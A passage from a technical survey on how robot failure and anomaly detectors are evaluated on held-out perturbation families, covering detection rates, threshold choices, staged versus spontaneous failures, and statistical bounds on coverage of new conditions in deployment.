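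| Detector | Learns from mistakes | Familiar tasks and mistakes | New mistakes | New tasks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJigsaw-Supervised | Yes | 0.946 | 0.690 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
| UR-DMU | Yes | 0.885 | 0.613 | 0.718 | 0.639 |
| FlowJigsaw-SSL | No | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| Jigsaw-VAD | No | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.669 | 0.576 |
| FIDeL | No | 0.563 | 0.521 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

The supervised FlowJigsaw beat the normal-only version by 0.21 on familiar mistakes (drops and failed grasps) but trailed it by 0.106 on new ones (collisions and failed placements). A team that tested only on the familiar mistakes would have chosen the supervised version without seeing that it did worse on the new ones.

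Unfamiliarity may not explain all of the supervised detector's fall from 0.946 to 0.690, because collisions and failed placements may also be harder to see on video than drops. The normal-only detectors provide a rough check, because they trained on none of the labelled mistakes. FlowJigsaw-SSL did better on collisions and failed placements than on drops and failed grasps, but Jigsaw-VAD and FIDeL did worse. The fairest comparison is between the two FlowJigsaw versions, which share most of their design, and this comparison suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for the whole fall. But one pair of detectors is weak evidence, and FlowJigsaw-SSL's training on artificially disturbed motion may have happened to prepare it for collisions.

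Rotating which types are held out would provide much better evidence. Training on collisions and failed placements and testing on drops would reverse the roles, so the researchers could compare scores for the same type of mistake with and without it in the training data. RoboVAD uses two types for training, one for validation and two for testing, which resembles a single round of the nested protocol. Five types allow 30 such splits, and the published results cover one.

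When both the task and the mistake were new, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.70 calculated frame by frame. When Dura and colleagues instead calculated an AUROC for each run and averaged those, UR-DMU reached 0.719. With either method, the results are far below the best ones on familiar tasks and mistakes.

Dura and colleagues use "unseen" to mean absent from the training data, which is the weakest requirement for an unknown condition. The two FlowJigsaw detectors also started from random weights, so their networks had no earlier exposure through pretraining to collisions, one of the withheld types. It is more doubtful that the detectors were designed without knowledge of the withheld types. The researchers recorded the mistakes themselves, and they say they focused on motion because slips, drops and collisions disturb the expected movement.

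Unclear boundaries between types can also let information about the held-out type into training. Two of the researchers independently labelled 50 runs by type of mistake. Their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they resolved the differences through discussion. But a cube that lands beside its target and rolls away could be labelled either a drop or a failed placement, and when either type is held out, that choice determines whether the run can appear in training.

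### Testing on several families without training on them

The detector of Römer and colleagues avoids the bias from known failures by using no disturbed runs at all. It works with policies that start from random noise and turn it into a planned sequence of actions in small steps. At each step, a network calculates a velocity, which is the direction and size of the next change. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the policy separately and measure how much their velocities differ:

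$$u = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell} \left\| v^{(1)}(x_\ell) - v^{(2)}(x_\ell) \right\|^2$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the partly formed plan at step $\ell$, $N$ is the number of steps, and $s_\ell$ measures progress from pure noise at 0 to a finished plan at 1. The score averages this quantity over several random starts. Later disagreements count more, with the weight rising from 0.25 at $s = 0.2$ to 4 at $s = 0.8$. In familiar situations the two copies should produce similar plans, because their training data covered what to do.

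For each of ten tasks, the researchers recorded the highest score in each of 20 successful undisturbed runs and set the threshold at the 90% quantile of these scores. They tested the detector on 300 policy runs per family, each of which could succeed or fail. The policy succeeded in 79% of undisturbed runs.

| Family | Policy success rate | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
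|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 34% | 90% | 46% | 0.72 |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 94% | 34% | 0.80 |
| Starting position | 39% | 91% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Background | 55% | 94% | 40% | 0.77 |
| Lighting | 60% | 94% | 34% | 0.80 |
| Object layout | 64% | 86% | 23% | 0.81 |

The detection rates are high and quite even. The threshold is set so that only about 10% of successful undisturbed runs should raise an alarm, but between 23% and 46% of successful disturbed runs did. The calibration guarantee doesn't apply to the disturbed runs because they come from different conditions.

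These results also allow a small leave-one-factor-out calculation. A detector that measures how widely the policy's possible actions spread had the best balanced accuracy for camera changes, at 0.73. A team that withheld camera changes and chose a detector by its average on the other five families would pick the disagreement detector, which averages 0.79 compared with 0.75 for the action-spread detector. The disagreement detector gets 0.72 on camera changes, only 0.01 below the best, so in this case the ranking on known families carries over well.

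The ranking changes if the aim is to detect novelty rather than failure. Römer and colleagues also tested a score from FAIL-Detect that responds to unusual observations. It caught 99% of failures but raised an alarm on 63% of successful runs, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.68. Every disturbed run was novel, though, whether or not the robot succeeded. Since the policy succeeded in about half of them, this score must have flagged roughly 81% of disturbed runs, against 64% for the disagreement detector.

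Römer and colleagues left the seventh family, reworded instructions, out of the results because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those runs, which left far fewer successes than failures. This is a reasonable objection to calculating balanced accuracy, since 300 runs would contain only about 18 successes, spread over ten tasks. But the other 280 or so runs would be failures, enough to report the detection rate on its own.

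The omission matters because this family harmed the policy most. The mean balanced accuracy over the six families is 0.78. If the detector had performed at chance on reworded instructions, the mean over seven would have been 0.74. It might have done better than chance, because in a separate experiment with five versions of each instruction, its score tended to rise as the policy's success rate fell. However, that experiment didn't involve alarms.

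None of the six families influenced training or thresholds, but test results may have influenced the design. For a variant that needs less compute, the researchers replaced the second copy of the policy with a randomly altered version of the first and tried 64 combinations of noise levels in two parts of the network. Its balanced accuracy on real-robot runs was between 0.66 and 0.68 over the best range of settings, and they report 0.68. That figure is probably a little optimistic for a new task, though the narrow range suggests that the exact choice of settings didn't matter much.

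A result for one family can also depend heavily on the task. In the real-robot tests, the only disturbance was new objects in the background. The main detector caught 86% of failures when the robot placed a bowl on a plate, 64% when it stacked bowls and 30% when it put a Lego brick in a drawer. Withholding a family while keeping the same tasks would miss this variation, so RoboVAD's separate column for new tasks is useful.

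### Training on disturbances like those in the test

SAFECAST builds on SAFE, an earlier detector that uses a small network to predict from a robot policy's internal activity whether a run will fail. SAFE is trained on both successful and failed runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues add disturbed runs to its training data, to the data used to set its threshold, or to both. In simulation, these runs contain extra objects irrelevant to the task, or instructions reworded without changing their meaning.

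Rajaprakash and colleagues then test on LIBERO-Plus, which also includes reworded instructions and changes to the objects in the scene. Adding runs is a sensible way to prepare for expected conditions, and they acknowledge that the added runs need to represent likely deployment conditions. But the test can't show how well the detector handles unfamiliar families, because some of the families in it closely resemble the training disturbances.

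The table gives the results in simulation for two policies, π0 and OpenVLA, averaged over a range of thresholds.

| Detector | F1, π0 | F1, OpenVLA | Reported ROC-AUC, π0 | Reported ROC-AUC, OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm on every run | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0 | 0 |
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.327 | 0.594 |
| SAFE with disturbed training runs | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.428 | 0.651 |
| SAFE with disturbed threshold runs | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.438 | 0.678 |
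| SAFECAST (both) | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.447 | 0.801 |

For the last two columns, Rajaprakash and colleagues vary the tolerated false alarm level, plot the detection rate against the actual false alarm rate at each level, and measure the area under only the part of the curve that these points cover. An alarm that always sounds produces a single point with no area under it, so it gets 0 here, although its ordinary AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every run the same score. SAFE's 0.327 therefore doesn't mean that it did worse than guessing.

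This measure can rise even if the detector doesn't get better at separating failures from successes. For a detector that scores runs at random, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the area is $0.6^2/2 = 0.18$ if the thresholds cover false alarm rates from 0 to 0.6, and about 0.41 if they cover rates from 0 to 0.9. Adding disturbed runs only to the threshold data raised the reported area for π0 from 0.327 to 0.438, even though the detector's scores didn't change. Some of that gain may be real, because SAFE's threshold varies during a run and its shape can affect which runs raise an alarm. The rest may come from covering more of the curve.

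The gains are more modest in F1, where SAFECAST improves on SAFE by 0.04 for π0 and 0.014 for OpenVLA. OpenVLA failed in 71% of the test runs, so sounding the alarm on every run would give an F1 of 0.831. On a real robot controlled by π0, SAFECAST raised F1 from 0.409 to 0.541, but an alarm on every run would have scored 0.732. The gains over SAFE are fairly consistent across policies, but they are little evidence of how useful the alarm would be to someone operating the robot.

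### How much do the families resemble each other?

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested whether training on more families prepares a detector better for an unfamiliar one. They used three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions with a negation, such as one not to place the bowl anywhere except on the plate. Combining the variants within a family worked at least as well as using only one. But replacing the original extra objects and rewordings with the new families generally made the detector worse, even when they used all the new families together. The main exception was the reported ROC-AUC for π0.

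This result is hard to interpret because the scores cover all of LIBERO-Plus at once. Training on coloured lighting might have greatly improved detection under new lighting but harmed it after camera changes, and the total would show only the net effect. Rajaprakash and colleagues also kept the amount of training constant, so the detector trained less on each run when there were more runs.

A table with one row for each training family and one column for each test family would separate these effects. If training on lighting improved detection only under changes of lighting and table surface, those two families would be closely related for that detector, and success on one would add little evidence about the other. Römer and colleagues report results by test family, but their detector trains on no disturbances, so there are no training families to compare. SAFECAST's experiments vary the training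 family but don't separate the results by test family.

Engineers usually group families by physical cause, but families with a common cause can differ in how hard they are to detect, and families with unrelated causes can look alike to a detector. Three of the nine lander faults enlarge the lander's movements, either always, gradually, or only when the main engine fires. PEDM did much worse on the third than on the other two, so catching the constant version doesn't reliably predict catching the version that depends on the engine. New lighting and a new camera, on the other hand, might change the images in ways that a particular detector can't tell apart.

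The grouping also affects what the developers know when they choose a detector. If they withhold the three scaling faults together, PEDM's mean on the remaining six is 0.906 and its mean on the withheld three is 0.811. PEDM was the best detector on all three, so withholding them together takes away some of the strongest evidence in its favour, and another detector might win the selection. If they withhold one at a time, the other two remain as hints. Broad families therefore make the stricter test, but they leave fewer rounds and less data for development. (How many families are enough is a separate statistical question.)

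SAFECAST uses a check that could help find withheld runs that closely resemble training runs. While collecting disturbed runs, the researchers compare the path of the robot's hand with the paths in runs they have already accepted, allowing for differences in speed, and reject a new run if it is too similar to an earlier one from the same task with the same outcome. An independent tester could compare withheld runs with training runs in the same way, and report the detection rate separately for withheld runs that have no close match. Comparing hand paths wouldn't be enough, since two runs can follow the same path under very different lighting, so the tester would also need to compare the camera images and sensor readings.

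## Tests with physical perturbations on real robots

In a physical perturbation test, people disturb a real robot, its sensors or its surroundings. If someone knocks the spoon of a robot that is feeding them, the force on the handle, the torques in the arm, the position of the spoon and the sound in the room can all change at once. In a simulator, by contrast, a program can remove a gripper's friction and leave everything else unchanged. Physical tests expose the detector to these combined effects, with real contact and timing. Unplanned events also occur, such as a collision after a missed alarm.

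Researchers still choose the disturbances, though, and they avoid ones that could break the robot or injure a volunteer. They stage most physical disturbances because rare faults take too long to occur on their own. A fault that occurs in one run in 1,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in 25 runs, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If each run lasts 43 seconds, that is about 36 hours of robot time, not counting resetting the scene.

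### Twelve ways to disturb a meal

Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, tested a robot that scoops up food and brings it to a person's mouth. They used fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted outcome to its possible causes, to define 12 types of anomaly. These included the participant touching the robot, eating aggressively or missing the spoon, as well as spoon collisions, noise in the room and system freezes. For the anomalies that participants caused, the researchers showed them videos of what to do but let them choose the exact timing and force. This gives more natural variation than a program that injects the same fault each time.

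The detector reads 17 signals: sound, the force on the spoon, seven joint torques, and the positions of the spoon and the mouth. A network trained on normal runs compresses these signals into three numbers and reconstructs the distribution of readings it would expect. The score measures how improbable the actual readings $x_t$ are under that distribution, which has mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$:

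$$s_t = -\log p(x_t;\, \mu_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Even normal runs score higher at some stages than at others, so the alarm threshold is the score expected at the current stage plus a constant.

The test used 352 runs by eight people, and 160 of the runs were anomalous. The AUROC was 0.871 with all 17 signals and 0.856 with four hand-picked features. The 17-signal version also had 1,203 extra normal runs for pretraining, so the additional signals may not explain the whole gain. Two other detectors did slightly worse with all the signals than with the four features.

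Park and colleagues withheld one participant at a time, which tests how well the detector works on a new person but not on a new kind of disturbance. None of the 12 types of disturbance appeared in the training data, but the team had collected the 352 runs for an earlier detector, so they already knew these disturbances when they designed the new detector. The participants were also able-bodied adults whom the researchers had told to keep their upper bodies still. Someone with involuntary movements might disturb the spoon in ways that none of them did.

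### Plugs, screws and sandpaper

Anomaly detection may be less accurate when an industrial robot is in contact with something. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) cite voraus-AD, a dataset of robot pick-and-place runs published by Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues in 2023, as a sign of this. They tested it on three tasks that depend on contact: plugging in a cable, driving a screw and polishing a metal part. A learned policy controlled the cabling robot, and conventional programs controlled the other two.

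They recorded 20 normal runs of cabling, 140 of screwing and 30 of polishing, plus 140 disturbed runs, about ten for each disturbance. Their detector also compresses and reconstructs the robot's signals, here mainly its position, speed and contact forces. The threshold for each signal is the largest reconstruction error in normal runs held out from training. The last two columns of the table compare this rule with the best threshold for each disturbance, which requires recordings of that disturbance to find.

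| Task | Disturbance | AUROC | F1, threshold from normal runs | F1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Person pushes the robot's wrist | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Cabling | Rotated plug | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Cabling | Workpiece moved | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Cabling | Connector too small | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Cabling | No plug, or a wrong object | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Screwing | No screw | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
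| Screwing | Blocked hole | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Screwing | Screwdriver misses the hole | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Screwing | Hole without a thread | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Polishing | Person pushes the robot's wrist | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Polishing | Rough surface | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Workpiece moved by under 3 cm | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
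| Polishing | Rigid obstacle | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The two pushes average 0.97 and the other 12 disturbances average 0.71, so a test made up only of pushes would have greatly overstated performance. Grambow and colleagues anticipated this by distinguishing external disturbances, such as a person bumping into the robot, from process-related failures, such as a badly aligned plug. External disturbances tend to change the signals more, and a factory can prevent many of them by fencing off the robot.

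In polishing, the detector reliably caught only the push. Grambow and colleagues point out that the contact force varies a lot even in normal polishing. Its range averaged 28 newtons in normal runs, and also in runs with a rough surface or a displaced workpiece. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not the 0.14 for the wrong sandpaper, which means that the detector usually rated disturbed readings as more normal than undisturbed ones.

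The high F1 scores in the last column are misleading for these faults. If about 90% of the test data counted as anomalous, a detector that always raised an alarm would score about 0.95. Grambow and colleagues also think their F1 scores give too little weight to false alarms.

The detector scored 0.99 on a missing plug but only 0.52 on a missing screw. Without the plug, the force range fell from 7 newtons to 0.2, and the detector also received the position of the gripper's fingers. Without the screw, the force range fell only from 37 newtons to 27, and the detector had no gripper reading. These differences probably explain much of the gap in scores, and they mean that detecting a missing part in one task is weak evidence that the same fault will be detected in another.

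Some effects would have been hard to predict from the intervention. After the researchers displaced an object, reconstruction was often poor for signals unrelated to the arm's position. In live use, small differences in the robot's starting pose set off false alarms. The start of a disturbance was also uncertain because an operator marked it by hand. In some runs the operator seems to have marked it too early, which made the measured delay zero.

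The cabling result for the moved workpiece also depended on the length of the input window. The AUROC was 0.78 with a window of 500 time steps, but below 0.4 with windows of 50 or 100. Because the researchers compared window lengths using this same fault, 0.78 probably overestimates performance on a new fault.

### A hand over the camera

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, connected a detector to a recovery system. After an alarm, the robot pauses for a few seconds. If the anomaly persists, the arm moves slightly, and if that fails too, it starts again from a new position. The detector stores a numerical description $z_k$ of each normal image from a camera on the robot's wrist, and raises an alarm when a new image $z_t$ is too far from all of them:

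$$\min_k \, d(z_t, z_k) > \tau$$

In the first task, an arm had to reach a door handle. The researchers blocked the view with a hand or another object, or started the arm where the handle was out of sight. They chose the threshold $\tau$ that gave the best F1 on 692 labelled images containing these kinds of disturbance. On another 467 images, the detector caught 82% of the 96 anomalous ones. Of its alarms, 74% were correct, which implies false alarms on about 7.5% of normal images. Because the threshold was tuned on the same kinds of disturbance, these figures describe performance on familiar perturbation families.

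When disturbances were introduced, the arm reached the handle in 15 of 20 runs with the detector and recovery system, and in none of 20 without them. Most of the remaining failures were unstaged collisions with the handle that the detector missed. An arm touching the handle probably looks much like an arm that has just reached it, so a camera may be the wrong sensor for this fault. Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force or sound sensing.

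In the second task, a different robot had to put a toy apple in a bowl. The researchers covered the camera or the bowl, took the bowl away, turned it upside down or shook it. Each disturbance lasted 5 to 8 seconds.

| Condition (25 runs each) | Runs in which the apple ended up in the bowl |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 14 (56%) |
| Disturbances, no detector or recovery | 12 (48%) |
| Disturbances, with detector and recovery | 15 (60%) |

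These are success rates, not detection rates, and a difference of three runs in 25 could easily be chance. The robot began a recovery in almost all of the disturbed runs, except when someone moved the bowl to blur the image. In the door task, blur caused false alarms instead, because the arm's own motion blurred some normal images.

The short disturbances suit a system that responds first by waiting. Dirt on a lens would still be there after eight seconds, and restarting from another position wouldn't remove it. The table therefore shows that this robot can sometimes survive temporary interference. That ability is useful in a room full of people, but it is much narrower than coping with unforeseen faults.

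### Induced and spontaneous failures

A person can also induce a failure by steering the robot into it. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built the BotFails dataset this way, as Dura and colleagues did for RoboVAD. BotFails covers ten tasks, from setting a table to soldering, and includes real failures and harmless anomalies, such as someone walking past in the background. For comparison, the researchers also let a learned policy do the soldering task by itself and recorded what went wrong.

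The FIDeL detector divides each camera image into patches and compares them with the patches expected at each moment of a normal demonstration. It uses the best-matching moment, so a run isn't considered anomalous just for being slow. The table gives AUROCs for FIDeL and four other scores.

| Detector | BotFails, person in control | Soldering, policy in control |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | 0.705 | 0.867 |
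| First FAIL-Detect score (logpZ0) | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Second FAIL-Detect score (lopO) | 0.583 | 0.762 |
| Image reconstruction error | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| Comparison of successive plans (from Sentinel) | Not possible | 0.536 |

Every detector that could run on both did better with the policy in control. But the first column averages ten tasks and the second covers only soldering, which may be easier to monitor, so the difference doesn't show that spontaneous failures are easier to detect. The second column also counts harmless anomalies, such as stray screws that the policy presumably didn't put on the workbench. A fair comparison would need induced and spontaneous failures of the same type in the same task.

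The entry is missing because Sentinel's detector needs a policy's plans, and there are none when a person steers the arm by hand. A deliberate mistake made this way can also look realistic on camera but lack the hesitation or jerky movement that might come before a policy's own mistake.

An experimenter can stage ten dropped cups and ten misplaced cups in an afternoon and measure the detection rate for each, but can't choose which mistakes a policy makes. Rolland and colleagues say that their policy-controlled recordings are more realistic but contain fewer types of anomaly, because they could not control what the policy did. In the bowl experiment of Santhanam and colleagues, the undisturbed policy failed in 11 of 25 runs, mostly by releasing the apple too early or bouncing it off the rim. Catching all 11 failures would show that a detector can detect this policy's usual mistakes, but it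 would be little evidence that the detector can detect a loose camera.

A middle course is to disturb the robot's surroundings and let the policy respond, so that only the cause is staged. The missed collisions with the door handle arose this way and revealed a weakness that the researchers had not set out to test.

### Cues that come with staging

A staged disturbance can include cues that a natural fault would not. Someone who turns a bowl upside down may put a hand in front of the camera, cast a shadow or shake the table. If the detector responds to the hand, the test counts this as detecting the overturned bowl. None of these experiments measured this effect, so its size is unknown, but a simple calculation shows that it could be large.

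Suppose the hand alone sets off an alarm with probability $h$ and the fault alone with probability $f$. If the two act independently, the detection rate in the staged test is

$$D = 1 - (1-h)(1-f)$$

With $h = 0.8$ and $D = 0.9$, this gives $f = 0.5$. The detector would catch 90% of the staged faults but only half of the same faults if no hand were present.

Testers could estimate $h$ with sham runs, in which someone reaches into the scene and withdraws without changing anything. The harmless anomalies in BotFails and the soldering recordings are fairly similar. When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering images on which FIDeL correctly raised no alarm fell by 23 percentage points, measured before a vision-language model filtered the alarms. If such a detector raised an alarm because of a tester's hand, the alarm could easily be counted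 as detecting the perturbation.

The problem depends on the sensor and the disturbance. A hand covering the camera is itself the disturbance. Grambow and colleagues' detector has no camera, so it gets no image of the person pushing the arm, although a person's push may build up differently from a collision with a shelf. Signs of a person's presence also don't guarantee an alarm. Whoever moved the bowl to blur the image was presumably close to it, yet the detector in that test missed the disturbance.

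Tests with staged faults can also underestimate how well a detector would do on natural ones. A worn gripper might slip a little for weeks before it drops anything, and a detector that tracks gradual change could use those early signs, which a staged drop lacks.

### Tasks that suit the detector

Researchers can also tailor a physical test to a detector by choosing which tasks to include. *Robot-WATCHDOG*, from the same team as BotFails, describes a detector that tracks the centre of each object in the camera image. Its main score, TPC, adds up how far each object strays from the nearest demonstrated path and how much the correlations between the objects' movements differ from those in the demonstrations. This can reveal that a cup is in the wrong place relative to a plate, even if the arm moved normally. The method is less suited to tasks that involve poured coffee, which has no fixed centre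 to track, or cloth, which changes shape.

The paper uses only four of the ten BotFails tasks: setting the table, putting away dishes, sorting vegetables and sorting groceries. It excludes making coffee, pouring coffee, sorting screws, measuring voltage, pressing buttons and soldering because, it says, the method needs rigid objects that a tracker can tell apart. Pouring coffee clearly fails this requirement because coffee is a fluid, and the paper names soldering as a case without clearly separate objects. Sorting screws was presumably excluded because the screws, though rigid, look alike.

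*Robot-WATCHDOG* states openly that its average covers only four of the ten tasks. This restriction is reasonable, since a soldering score doesn't help someone who wants a robot to set tables. But it excludes all four industrial tasks, so the average describes only household sorting and tidying. TPC's mean AUROC on the four included tasks is 0.891. If it did no better than chance on the other six, its mean over all ten would be 0.66.

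The choice of tasks may also change which detector scores highest. In FIDeL's own paper, FIDeL had the highest AUROC and image reconstruction did no better than chance. On the four tasks that remain in the later paper, image reconstruction scored 0.656 and FIDeL 0.593. The change of tasks may not fully explain this reversal, because the later paper counts only failures as anomalous, while the earlier comparison also included harmless anomalies.

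The team added two tasks, setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. The failures it illustrates include misplaced and swapped objects, a dropped object and an item in the wrong bin, which are mostly errors that object positions can reveal. The detector ignores orientation, so positions alone would not reveal a cup lying on its side in the right place. TPC's AUROC was 0.989 on table-setting but 0.762 on the conveyor belt, where the objects never start in exactly the same positions. A second version of the detector, which predicts how the objects will move, reached 0.854 there.

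## Why a high detection rate can overstate coverage of new conditions

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on all 180 disturbed runs of a test with nine perturbation families and 20 runs per family, the size of the moon-lander benchmark. It is tempting to conclude that the detector will catch nearly everything new that the robot meets. But this is a claim about coverage, the share of novel conditions in deployment that the detector would catch, and it follows from the detection rate only with the help of four premises:

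1. The test measured the detection rate accurately.
2. The tested families were unknown to the detector.
3. The tested families represent the new conditions that deployment will bring.
4. Flagging novelty catches failures.

A team can check most of these premises with data it already has, but not the premise that the tested families represent deployment, because that one concerns conditions nobody has recorded yet.

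### The measured rate

A detection rate depends on both the score and its threshold, and changing the threshold can change the rate greatly. FIPER, a failure detector by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm when its scores for unusual observations and uncertain actions both exceed their thresholds. The researchers also tried raising an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, and tried three ways of setting the thresholds from successful runs.

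| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Plain quantile at each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Plain quantile at each time step | 100% | 95% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, varying over the run | 98% | 82% |
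| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |

The detector with a perfect detection rate is useless because it also interrupts 95% of the runs that would have succeeded. The 91% in the top row comes from the one type of threshold that the paper's false-alarm guarantee does not cover. The detection rates themselves have no guarantee because, as Römer and colleagues point out, proving one would require failure data.

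Setting a threshold from few runs adds further uncertainty. For the real chair task, Agia sets Sentinel's threshold at the 95% quantile of scores from 10 normal runs. With so few runs, the chance of a false alarm is between 9% and 18% instead of 5%, even if a new normal run is exchangeable with those 10. A lower threshold also catches more failures, so part of a high detection rate may come from the detector raising alarms more often than intended.

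Römer and colleagues found another distortion in detectors that sum a score over the whole run. A successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, but a failed one often continues until the time limit, so its score accumulates for longer. These detectors therefore recognise failures mainly by their length. A timer set to the length of the longest normal run would catch many of the same failures about as late.

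### What the detector already knew

A perturbation family can influence a detector without appearing in its training data, either because the developers chose settings on it or because it closely resembles a family they used. Testing the same detectors on familiar and unfamiliar material can show the effect of familiarity. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced the failure detector that SAFECAST later extended, made this comparison with robot tasks. For the simulated household tasks, the researchers randomly chose three of ten to withhold from every detector, and repeated this with three different splits.

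One detector measures how far the policy's internal features lie from those recorded on the familiar tasks. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, its AUROC was 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.67 on withheld ones. In the worst combination, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Another detector measures how much ten sampled actions differ from one another, so it has little to learn from particular tasks. It scored 0.71 on both familiar and withheld tasks.

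### Many runs, few families

Now suppose that the detector really did catch all 180 runs, with a sensible threshold and no help from familiarity. If it misses a share $p$ of independent runs, the probability of seeing no miss in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the share missed is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

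The bound depends on what we count.

| What we count | $n$ | 95% upper bound on the share missed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, treated as independent | 180 | 1.7% |
| Runs in a single family | 20 | 14% |
| Families | 9 | 28% |

The 1.7% bound applies only to further runs from the same nine families in the same proportions. Even for those runs it is too low, because runs within a family tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes were 0.5, the 180 runs would carry about as much information as $180/(1+19\times 0.5) \approx 17$ independent runs, and the bound would be about 16%. We can't estimate that correlation from a test with no misses.

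The 28% bound is the relevant one for claims about new families, and adding runs to the existing families doesn't lower it. With 2,000 runs per family and no misses, the bound for runs would fall to about 0.02%, but the detector could still miss more than a quarter of all families.

Lowering the upper bound on the share of new families a detector misses to 10% takes 29 tested families with no misses. Lowering it to 5% takes 59, and 1% takes 299. One miss in nine families raises the bound from 28% to 43%, and reaching 5% with one miss takes 93 families instead of 59. The robot-feeding test is one of the more varied physical tests, with 12 kinds of disturbance, but catching all 12 would still leave a bound of 22%.

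These figures assume that the researchers drew the test families at random from all those the robot will meet, but nobody has a list of those. The families in a test are ones that somebody could name, simulate and repeat without wrecking the robot, and researchers sometimes leave out tasks that don't suit their detector. Suppose a robot will meet 100 families, and its detector catches all 60 that are easy to simulate and misses all 40 that are hard to simulate. A test with nine of the easy families will show no misses, so the calculated upper bound on the share missed will be 28%, although the true share is 40%.

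*SAFE* picks its withheld tasks at random, so its results are a fair guide to other tasks in the same simulated suite, but not to tasks outside it.

*FailBench* (2026), a comparison of 13 failure detectors, describes a related problem. When a benchmark's failures come from a fixed procedure, the procedure can leave a trace in the recordings, and a detector can score well by recognising it. Two of the data sources in *FailBench* came from projects that were not testing failure detection, so nobody had built failures into them for that purpose, and both were among the hardest in the comparison. This suggests that constructed failures can be easier to detect than those that arise for other reasons, although two sources are too few to show how often this is true.

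The number of families also depends on how researchers group the perturbations. A detector that caught all four block changes in Ward and colleagues' test would have a bound of 53% if the changes count as four families and 78% if they count as two. A team could also split sensor noise by joint and severity into 60 "families" and claim a bound below 5% without testing a second mechanism. The calculation only makes sense if catching one family barely changes the chance that the detector catches another.

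If researchers draw families from a list with equal probability, the bound limits the share of families that the detector misses, so one missed family could still cause most of the incidents. To limit the share of novel events that the detector misses, they would have to draw each family with a probability equal to its share of those events in deployment.

### Events outside the tested families

Another approach is to make the untested part explicit. Let $u$ be the share of novel events in deployment that fall outside the tested families, $d$ the detection rate inside them, and $d'$ the unknown detection rate outside. Coverage is then

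$$C = (1-u)\,d + u\,d'$$

Since $d'$ can be anything from 0 to 1,

$$(1-u)\,d \;\le\; C \;\le\; (1-u)\,d + u$$

With $d = 0.95$ and $u = 0.3$, coverage lies between 0.665 and 0.965. The table shows how this range changes with $u$ when $d$ stays at 0.95.

| Share of novel events outside the tested families | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 0.955 |
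| 30% | 0.665 | 0.965 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.975 |

The width of the range equals $u$, so a better score on the tested families can't narrow it. With $u = 0.3$, raising the detection rate $d$ on those families from 0.95 to 1 would raise the lowest possible coverage only from 0.665 to 0.70. Keeping $d$ at 0.95 and extending the test until $u$ fell to 0.1 would raise the lowest possible coverage to 0.855. To promise at least 90% coverage with $d = 0.95$, a team needs $u$ to be about 5% or less.

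The lowest coverage, 0.665, assumes that the detector misses everything outside the tested families. Even a detector that can't recognize a condition will still raise false alarms during it, and a false alarm rate of 5% would raise this coverage to 0.68. Coverage could still fall below 0.68, because a new condition can make alarms rarer. For example, the polishing detector of Grambow and colleagues gave the wrong sandpaper a more normal score than the right one. If the detector does half as well outside the tested families as inside them, coverage is about 0.81, but that assumption needs its own evidence. No general figure can be derived from theory, because every useful detector has blind spots.

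The detection rate within the tested families should also be weighted by how often each family occurs in deployment. Suppose a test gives equal weight to ten families, and the detector catches all events in nine of them and half of those in the tenth. Its average is 95%. If the tenth family makes up 60% of the deployment events that fall within these ten families, the relevant $d$ is 0.70. With $u = 0.3$, the lowest possible coverage is then 0.49. The mix of severities in the test also has to match deployment.

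In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use the same equation for a classifier's accuracy. They divide the classifier's inputs into situations with enough examples in the data and "blind" situations with too few. They call the result a ceiling on accuracy, but the equation is a weighted average, which gives a ceiling only if we add a limit on the classifier's accuracy in the blind situations.

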